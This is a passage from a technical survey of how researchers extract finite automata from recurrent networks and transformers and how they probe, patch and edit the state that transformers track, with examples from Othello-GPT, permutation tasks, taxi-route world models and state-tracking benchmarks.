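A weighted automaton can represent a network that outputs probabilities. It has an initial row vector I, a matrix E for each symbol and a final column vector F, and it gives the string w₁w₂…wₙ the weight

I · E_w₁ · E_w₂ ⋯ E_wₙ · F.

A DFA is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1. For the modulo-3 machine, I and F are both (1, 0, 0), with F written as a column. The matrix for 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and the matrix for 1 rotates its entries by one place.

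Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extended L* to probabilistic automata in 2019, and Takamasa Okudono and colleagues extended it to weighted automata in 2020. Two probabilities from a network rarely match exactly, so these methods need a looser definition of equivalence. Like L*, they also have trouble with large alphabets, because L* needs a row for each prefix in S extended by each symbol. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a machine of 40 states needs at least 800,000 rows.

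Wei, Zhang and Sun therefore went back to clustering in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022). They ran an LSTM on sentences, used k-means to group its output probabilities into states, and counted how often each word moved the LSTM from one state to another. Most of these counts are zero because most words are rare. One of their datasets, a collection of news titles, has 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total, and they estimate from the usual pattern of word frequencies that the median word occurs about twice. With 40 states, a word that occurs twice has nonzero counts in at most two of the 40 rows of its matrix.

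They compared three ways to fill the missing rows. One uses zeros, and another makes every next state equally likely. Their own method borrows from the rows of states with similar outputs and gives the automaton some chance of staying where it is. The figures show how often each automaton predicted the same label as the LSTM:

| Method | News topics (7 labels) | Toxic comments (2 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
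| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Similar states, with two further adjustments | 84% | 94% |

One adjustment makes the automaton more likely to stay in its current state after every word. The other adds sentences with some words replaced by rare synonyms or an "unknown" marker, so that more transitions occur in the data.

The gains are large, but the filled rows are guesses about what the LSTM would do. The choice of states is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a faithful machine. Wei and colleagues group prefixes by the network's current output, but a state should also determine later outputs. On the modulo-3 language, their grouping could merge remainders 1 and 2. This may matter little for classifying news titles, where the current prediction often contains most of the relevant information, but it rules the method out for tasks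 that depend on progress through a sequence that the current output doesn't show.

### Extracting automata from transformers

A transformer has no hidden vector that it updates from one symbol to the next, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (*Automata Extraction from Transformers*, 2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer. They used BERT, which reads a whole string at once, and took as its "state" the last-layer vector at a special marker placed before the string. The recurrent network learned to match both this vector and BERT's answers. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

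On the languages that BERT learned perfectly, including Tomita grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7, the extracted automaton agreed with BERT on every test string. The results for other languages are harder to interpret:

| Language | BERT's accuracy | Recurrent network's agreement with BERT | Automaton's agreement with BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
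| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |

About half the strings in each dataset belonged to the language, so an accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing. On parity, the automaton agreed with BERT on almost every string, while the recurrent network agreed with BERT on only about half. The automaton therefore disagreed with the recurrent network on about half the strings, even though it was supposed to describe that network. Perhaps BERT gave nearly every string the same answer and the extraction stopped at a one-state automaton, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

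The automata had around 30 states for the languages BERT failed to learn. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. I don't find this convincing, because the recurrent network was a poor copy of BERT on these languages, so the extra states may come from the recurrent network.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, make a similar objection to the intermediate network and instead divide up the transformer's own activations just before the step that produces its output. To follow a transition, they add a symbol to the string and rerun the transformer from the beginning.

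This is more direct, but it weakens the reasoning behind the cells. If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same hidden vector, it must give the same outputs when the same continuation follows either string. This may not hold for a transformer, because its next computation also uses the activations stored for every earlier position.

Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines, so the entries in the observation table can be any output label, not just 0 or 1. This makes learning much easier if the network's task is to output the current state. For the modulo-3 machine, the labels 0, 1 and 2 would separate all three states in the first column, and the learner would need no counterexample.

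They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For each language and kind of training, they trained three networks. The percentages below cover the last ten positions of the test strings:

| Language | Training strings | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Correct machine extracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
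| Only 1s | Accepted and rejected | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Only 1s | Accepted only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | Accepted and rejected | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | Accepted only | 41.7% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Parity | Accepted and rejected | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The two rows with 100% agreement and no correct machine are successful extractions. Both languages have a dead-end state, which a string enters when it breaks the rule and can't leave. The transformers trained only on accepted strings didn't learn this state because no accepted string reaches it, so the extracted machines were correct to leave it out.

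Sequence accuracy, a common score, can hide this kind of error. It counts a string as accepted only if the network predicts that every symbol in it is allowed. Once the network has flagged one forbidden symbol, its later predictions don't affect the result, so it can score 100% without representing the dead end.

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity row shows that it can also find the correct machine when the transformer hasn't. Two of the three extractions returned the two-state parity machine, even though the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance by the end of the test strings. In both cases, the breadth-first check had accepted the machine after comparing only short strings.

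## Probing and altering the state a transformer tracks

A transformer can read its stored activations for every earlier position, so it can compute the state at each position from the whole history, without using the state it computed one position earlier.

Suppose an attention head in a transformer for the modulo-3 language gives equal weight to every symbol read so far. On 1101 it returns the share of 1s, 3/4. Multiplying this by the length gives the count, 3, and the feedforward layer then only has to return the remainder after division by 3, which is 0. The network repeats this calculation over all the symbols read so far at each position, and never adds 1 to an earlier remainder.

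If we label each position with the remainder of its count, the labels follow the machine's transitions perfectly, but the transformer does not compute each count from the previous one. In the earlier recurrent network example, with base string 111, replacing the remainder after two symbols changed the final answer. In the transformer, overwriting the count at the second position changes nothing at the third, because the third position counts the original symbols again. To change the final answer, we have to overwrite the count at the last position.

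### Shortcuts through the history

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such solutions for finite machines in general. The network's task is to output the machine's state after every symbol. Simulating one transition per layer takes T layers for a string of T symbols. They defined a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each T, whose depth grows more slowly than T. They looked for networks of moderate width, since a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every string.

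Every finite machine has a shortcut that combines transitions instead of states, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length T. In the modulo-3 machine, the symbol 1 means "add 1" and 0 means "add 0". Given 11010110, the first layer combines neighbouring pairs into "add 2", "add 1", "add 1" and "add 1". The second layer combines these into "add 0" and "add 2", and the third gives "add 2" for the whole string. Eight symbols take three layers, and 1,000 take ten. The activations in the middle layers describe changes of state, so a researcher who looks there for the current state may not find it.

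Many machines have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on T. Liu and colleagues prove this for solvable machines, which the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 breaks down into modular counters, such as the modulo-3 machine, and simple memory units. A machine that tracks arbitrary reshufflings of five objects is not solvable. No transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can simulate it at every length unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most researchers doubt.

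This doesn't contradict Li and Cotterell's result that no fixed-precision transformer can count modulo 3 on strings of every length. The shortcut uses a different network for each length, and the layer that looks up the remainder has to handle larger counts as strings get longer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a single eight-layer transformer can count modulo any prime at every length. That transformer uses an idealised form of attention, and its numerical precision increases with string length.

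Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random strings of 100 symbols from 19 machines. For every machine, even the one that tracks the reshuffling of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. With at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, these networks can't have simulated one transition per layer. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

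On parity, the transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and fell sharply on longer strings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd or even, so it fails on counts that were rare in training. This explanation fits the training data, since a random string of 100 symbols contains 75 or more 1s only about once in 3.5 million strings, and training used at most a million. An LSTM had perfect accuracy in all these tests.

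StateBench, a newer benchmark, shows how far this problem extends. Each exercise gives the starting values of several variables and a series of changes to them, and the model must work out the final values. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on exercises with 8 to 256 changes and tested them on exercises with up to 64,000.

| Level | Kind of change | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) |
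| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-trivial | Set a value that never changes | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect |
| Aperiodic | Replace a value with a new one | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect |
| Soluble | Add to the current value, modulo N | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect |
| General finite | Swap two variables | Not fully learned at training lengths | Perfect at training lengths only |

Transformers with a common way of encoding positions kept working on sequences up to roughly ten times the training length, while those with no position encoding failed on sequences any longer than those in training. The failure on the easiest level is surprising because even fixed-precision transformers can in theory solve it at any length, though training may not find that solution.

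### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a small model that reads a variable from a network's activations. To look for the remainder in a transformer, a researcher would:

1. Run the transformer on many strings and record its activations at a chosen layer after each symbol.
2. Label each activation with the true remainder.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activation, without changing the transformer.
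4. Measure its accuracy on strings that were not in its training data.

High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information for the probe to recover the remainder. But the probe may be doing much of the computation itself, like the state map that counted the 1s on a tape. If an activation contains only the count of 1s, a nonlinear probe can learn to compute the remainder from it. A linear probe can't, because it can only divide the number line into intervals, and an interval that contains 0 and 3 also contains 1 and 2. However, the linear probe would still score 100% if no test string had more than two 1s.

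Researchers use controls to find out where a probe's accuracy comes from. One is to compare the trained network with an untrained one, as with the clusters in recurrent networks, because only the improvement over this baseline can come from training. Another is to give the probe the input string itself. If it does as well on the string as on the activations, the network hasn't made the state any easier to read.

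The remaining control replaces the true labels with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on new strings should then fall to chance, which is about a third for the modulo-3 machine if the remainders are equally common. A higher score suggests that the same examples appear in both training and test data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang developed a stricter version in 2019, in which each word has a fixed random label that a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe that does well on this task could also have memorised its answers on the real one.

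### Overwriting the state

These controls don't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also intervene. One method, activation patching, is an interchange intervention in which the base is called the "corrupted" input and the source the "clean" input. The researcher measures how far the patch moves the network's answer from the one it gives on the corrupted input toward the one it gives on the clean input.

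Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure this with the score

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

Another method uses a probe to edit the activation directly, changing it until the probe decodes a different state. In a transformer, a single edit may not be enough, because later layers at the same position can attend to the unedited activations from earlier positions and restore the original state.

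### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only a list of the squares played, such as C5 and D6, with no board or rules.

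The trained model, Othello-GPT, chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, a second model was trained without any games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves. The second model's error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, hardly better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network, so the probe couldn't have worked out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

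To test whether the model used the board, they changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They edited the activations at the last sequence position from the fourth layer onward, so that later layers couldn't undo the change. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

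Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe on the same model to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for a linear probe that labelled discs black or white. The model represents the current player's discs in the same way whoever is playing, so the same representation means black on one turn and white on the next. To tell black from white, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because they were trained to predict black and white instead of ownership.

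Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. In the second half of the game, however, the model often found all the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has other ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in these endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board alongside those methods.

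Later work has repeated the probing on other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer model, but edits to such shallow models can be ineffective.

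### Two ways to compose permutations

The Othello experiments show that the model represents the board and that this representation affects its output, but not how the model computes the representation. Li, Guo and Andreas studied this question with a simpler task. They trained language models to read a sequence of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and output the order of the objects after each one. Most of the models were 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

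The task with three objects has six states and contains a version of the running example. It combines a parity bit with a modulo-3 counter, and each swap of two objects reverses the counter's direction.

They worked out in advance what each of four possible algorithms should look like inside the model:

| Algorithm | How the model finds the state | What probes should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | One reshuffling per layer | The share of readable states rises steadily with depth |
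| Parallel | All reshufflings at once | All states become readable after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Combines blocks that double in length at each layer | The share of readable states doubles at each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds parity at once and the rest in doubling blocks | Parity is readable early, and the share of readable states doubles at each layer |

They also used patching. They corrupted a sequence by changing its first reshuffling, then restored the clean activations from the start up to a chosen position. In the associative algorithm, the effect of the first reshuffling reaches twice as far with each layer, so the restored part must also double in length with each layer to bring back the right answer.

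Every model analysed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and probing and patching gave matching results for each. None showed evidence of step-by-step simulation. Applying one reshuffling per layer would take 100 layers for a sequence of 100, while combining reshufflings in blocks that double in length with each layer takes only seven.

Two models with the same architecture could learn different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

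The difference affected the models' mistakes. Associative models tended to remain accurate on longer sequences, and they began to get the parity and the full state wrong at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full state wrong. Probing only the final answer would not have revealed this difference, since both kinds of model learned the task at the training length.

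Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a model must show these patterns if it uses a given algorithm, but that the patterns don't prove it uses that algorithm. The evidence against sequential simulation is stronger than the evidence for the exact details of the other two algorithms.

### States that run together

Probes can also show where a model has failed to learn a machine's states. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that fixed-precision transformers without position encodings recognise exactly the languages whose minimal DFA never returns to a state after leaving it. The modulo-3 machine returns to state 0 after every third 1, so these transformers cannot recognise its language. They cannot recognise parity for the same reason.

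They tested such transformers on strings longer than any in training. For each of five languages the theory allows, at least one run was 100% accurate. On parity, the best of 15 runs reached only 52.1%, while every LSTM reached 100%.

They then trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages and probed for the DFA's state. A linear probe reduced all the activations at a position to two numbers before choosing a state. The states formed separate regions for LDP-1 and LDP-2, the two languages within the theory's limit, but overlapped for RDP-1, whose DFA can return to an earlier state. Reducing the activations to two numbers could cause some overlap, but a nonlinear probe couldn't separate the states perfectly either.

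The best model for RDP-1 still predicted an allowed symbol 98.3% of the time, so the score alone might not reveal a problem with how it tracks states. The overlapping states suggest that it never fully learned to distinguish some of them.

### When a readable state can't be edited

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, asked when editing a model's state works as well as editing a real simulator. They trained the same eight-layer transformer on different environments, so that differences in the results would come mainly from the environment. Four environments were versions of Othello, and others were versions of Rayworld, in which two discs move at constant speed and the model sees only which of 128 rays hit them.

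They tested three ways to edit the state:

- A linear edit makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the new state.
- A gradient edit changes the activations in many small steps until a nonlinear probe reads the new state.
- An inverse map is a separate network that learns to produce activations from simulator states. Its output replaces the model's activation at one layer.

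They scored each edit on the part of the prediction that should change. If d₀ is the distance from the model's new prediction to the correct output before the edit, and d₁ is the distance to the correct output after it, the score is

(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁).

The score is 1 if the prediction matches the edited world perfectly and −1 if it still matches the original. An edit counted as successful if it scored at least 0.4 and also reduced the error over the whole prediction by at least a quarter. The probe columns show the fraction of a simple guess's error that a linear probe removes, so a perfect probe scores 1.

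| Environment | Probe on inputs | Probe on model | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Discs placed next to one's own, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
| Discs placed next to one's own, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
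| Rayworld | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.59 |

The board was easiest to read but hardest to edit in games with standard placement and no flips. Every such game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. A linear probe can read the board perfectly from the list of moves, or even from an untrained model. The model doesn't need to store colour separately, and no game provides an example of what would follow if a disc had the other colour. In Myhill–Nerode terms, changing a disc's colour means separating two states that the task never distinguishes, so a failed edit doesn't mean that the model has lost track of the game.

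The other version without flips is harder to interpret because colour still affects which moves are legal. An inverse map trained on a single point in the game scored 0.86. The general inverse map scored 0.88 when the edit flipped two discs to give a board that a real game could reach. The model seems to represent colour in this version, and the poor scores in the table partly reflect the editing methods.

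In the standard version of Rayworld, a nonlinear probe for the discs' positions scored 0.973 on the trained model and 0.945 on an untrained one, so the probe's success is little evidence of what training added. Linear and gradient edits failed, but the inverse map worked. Brodjian and colleagues think the model gradually draws the next frame without ever forming a single record of where the discs are, and that the inverse map succeeds by writing in a rough version of that frame. If so, a successful edit doesn't establish that the model keeps the state the researcher had in mind.

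Changing the task made the model's state more like the simulator's. In a version with eight rays, each frame showed the scene from a different viewpoint. The model learned the viewpoint only after processing the history, so its activations had to work for every possible viewpoint. The linear edit's score rose from 0.21 to 0.55 and the gradient edit's from −0.07 to 0.42.

### Do transformers maintain state?

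In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that transformers are badly suited to tracking a changing state. If a model computes each state from the previous state and a new input, the new state has to sit in a deeper layer than the old one, because information in a transformer never flows from a deeper layer to a shallower one. The state moves one layer deeper at each step until there are no layers left. A 12-layer transformer that updated a modulo-3 remainder once per layer would run out of layers after 12 symbols.

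A state held in deep layers can also cause errors before the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues describe a study of the word "bank" in a story about fishing. The model resolved the word to "river bank" only in its deeper layers, so the shallow layers could not use that meaning when processing later words. When asked about a cash machine, the model could answer as if the story were about a financial bank. They acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

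The other main example is a guessing game. Gemini 3 (Fast) had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. This shows that the model failed to track the possible range, but it isn't good evidence about depth, because the earlier answers were all in the text and checking three answers for consistency doesn't require a long chain of updates.

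The experiments on permutations and Othello are evidence against the stronger claim that transformers don't represent state at all. In standard Othello, changing the model's internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules require. The permutation models also handled 100 updates with far fewer than 100 layers. Mozer and colleagues accept that such solutions exist and cite the permutation study as an example. They object that these solutions depend on the form of the updates and the length of the sequence, and that training may not find them.

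Much of the disagreement depends on what "maintain" means. A transformer can have an internal variable that matches the current state and determines its next output, and the evidence for this in Othello is strong. But a finite-state machine also computes its next state from the current one, and these experiments don't show transformers doing this. Brodjian and colleagues found that the Othello model gathers information from earlier moves in its early layers, forms the board around the fourth and fifth layers, and then finds the legal moves without returning to the earlier moves. It repeats this process after every move. To make an edit last for several steps, they also had to rewrite the model's history.

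A transformer can pass its state forward by writing it out as text. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, so the shallowest layer can use a result from the deepest. The model and its text together then work like a recurrent network, with the state stored in the text. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the intermediate states and to give more weight to recent text. These models, like the LSTM, remained perfectly accurate on longer parity strings. Mozer and colleagues consider writing out the state wasteful for routine updates, but it avoids the depth limit.

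Current models don't track state reliably over long inputs. In the StateBench tests reported in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well when each change set a variable to a given value. On modular addition and swaps, their scores fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. It's unclear from the scores whether a model made a mistake in its written steps or tried to find the answer without writing them all out.

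## Testing whether a transformer's outputs respect the true states

Probing and editing require access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. A model's outputs can also reveal whether it tracks the states of a known machine. If it does, the model should permit the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states. Both requirements follow from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned them into measurements called compression and distinction.

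### What next-step accuracy misses

Earlier studies often checked whether a model's most likely next symbol was legal. Suppose a transformer writes strings from the modulo-3 language and ends each one with an end marker. The symbols 0 and 1 are always legal, but the end marker is legal only in state 0. A model that chooses 0 or 1 at random and never writes the end marker would pass this check without tracking the state. The check also can't show whether a model distinguishes states 1 and 2, because the same next symbols are legal in both.

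Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the right language if it permits exactly the legal next symbols after every possible history, but getting those symbols almost right guarantees much less. In their version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Two different positions can also permit the same moves for hundreds of turns.

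### Compression and distinction

The model accepts a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01. Let L_m(s) be the set of continuations the model accepts after history s, and L_W(q) the set that the true machine permits from state q. Take two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary B_W contains the continuations that the machine permits from q₁ but not from q₂, and that differ only at their last symbol: every shorter beginning is legal from both states. The model's boundary B_m is the same thing for L_m(s₁) and L_m(s₂). Then

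recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) − L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) − L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|

where A − B means the members of A that are not in B. Distinction uses histories that lead to different states and reports both numbers. Compression uses histories that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The model scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

In the modulo-3 language, the histories 1 and 1111 lead to state 1, and 11 leads to state 2:

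| Continuation | Legal after 1? | Legal after 1111? | Legal after 11? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| end | no | no | no |
| 1, end | no | no | yes |
| 11, end | yes | yes | no |

A model passes the compression test on 1 and 1111 if it accepts the same continuations after both. To distinguish 1 from 11, it has to accept continuations such as "11, end" after 1 and reject them after 11. The shortest continuation in this boundary has three symbols, so a test that checks only the next symbol can't find it.

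The model that never finishes a string has perfect compression here but a distinction recall of 0. Another model might count correctly up to five 1s but give the end marker a probability below ε after six. It would fail the compression test because it would accept "11, end" after 1 but not after 1111. However, it might have had the correct remainder after both 1 and 1111 and gone wrong only later.

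Checking every continuation is impossible, so for each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations after one history and check whether the model accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects even one symbol. This test is strict because even if each continuation had only an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 55% of pairs would pass.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

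The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a series of moves in eight compass directions and an end marker. A state pairs the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi trips (120 million tokens), shortest paths with simulated traffic (1.7 billion) and random walks (4.7 billion). The shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin–destination pairs. The table's percentages for legal next turns are rounded, and no model predicted a legal turn every time.

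| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model nearly always distinguished different states, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. When the test covered only the next turn, the model's compression score, which measures how often it treats such routes alike, was 100%.

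To draw the map implied by this model's outputs, Vafa and colleagues had it generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program followed each ride on the real map and added a false street only when the model made an illegal turn, choosing the street that made the most later turns legal. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. For comparison, they added random errors to correct rides at the same rate. The map drawn from those rides looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random.

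They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. The destination always remained within reach.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | With traffic | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% valid rides | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

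A navigation system that fails after one or two unexpected turns isn't much use, and next-turn accuracy gave no warning of this.

### Othello and logic puzzles

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models. The model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, which fits the earlier evidence that editing its internal board changes its moves. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, only 5% of its games remained valid. Skilled games don't show a model whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad, a point Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

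The logic puzzles concerned three people in three seats. Each statement ruled out some arrangements, and the state was the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% for compression, but their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

In these tests, the language models judged whether a new statement was consistent with the earlier ones, with five new statements for each state. A model that made independent mistakes on 10% of these judgments would score about 0.37 for compression, even if it never systematically confused two states. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistent answers than of a wrong set of states. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

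*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested how well newer models, up to GPT-5, continue sequences from random three-state machines after seeing examples in the prompt. The models did worse than simple programs that look up what followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols. The task requires a model to work out the machine as well as track its state, so the results aren't comparable with compression scores.

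### Comparing chessboards by their legal moves

Another way to test state tracking is to have the model write out the state. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and had it write down the resulting board. They then compared the moves allowed by the model's board with those allowed by the true board. Comparing the boards square by square can be misleading, because a board that is only missing a king is 98% correct but is not a valid position.

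The precision score, p_m, is the chance that a random sequence of m moves that is legal on the written board is also legal on the true one. The recall score is the chance that a sequence legal on the true board is also legal on the written one. For sequences of four moves, GPT-4o's precision fell from about 0.6 after short games to 0.015 after the longest games, of 50 moves. Its next move was still almost always legal.

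The score falls quickly as m grows. If 90% of moves carried over at each step, p₄ would be 0.66. Harang and colleagues accept that a model can fail to write a board correctly for other reasons, such as formatting, so a low score doesn't prove that the model failed to track the game.

### Do models use the state on new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model assumes when it learns something new. For the modulo-3 machine, their method would work like this:

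1. Give each remainder a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 histories with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

A model that relies on the remainder should always give 1 and 1111 the same label, and should often give 1 and 11 different ones. If ŷ(x) is the predicted label for history x and φ(x) is its true state, the two scores before rescaling are

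R-IB = P(ŷ(x) = ŷ(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = P(ŷ(x) ≠ ŷ(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested models that had learned to predict moves along a line of five positions, or moves in Othello:

| Model | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
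| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

The trained models tended to group states by their legal next moves. On Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. Models that learned to output the board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. In the modulo-3 machine, this would be equivalent to merging remainders 1 and 2.

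However, the Othello scores are hard to interpret. Training the transformer on games lowered its D-IB and didn't improve its R-IB, but it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when it then learned to tell which colour had more discs. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores learn such tasks better, but of the trained models, the simple recurrent network had both the highest D-IB and the lowest accuracy on this task, 79.2%.

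They found a similar gap with planetary orbits, where the states are continuous. A transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but after further training to predict forces, its predictions implied a different and wrong law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In a small test without further training, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also mostly failed to predict forces from ten examples per solar system, although the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

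### Low compression with a good internal map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk taxi model. They could read the current intersection from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited that state to change the model's position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94.0% of intersections, the model then usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

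The model also seems to carry its position forward from step to step. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information stored at earlier steps, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 100% to 15%, while erasing the earlier moves had little effect. In this respect, the model is closer to a finite-state machine than the Othello model is, since the Othello model recomputes the board after every move.

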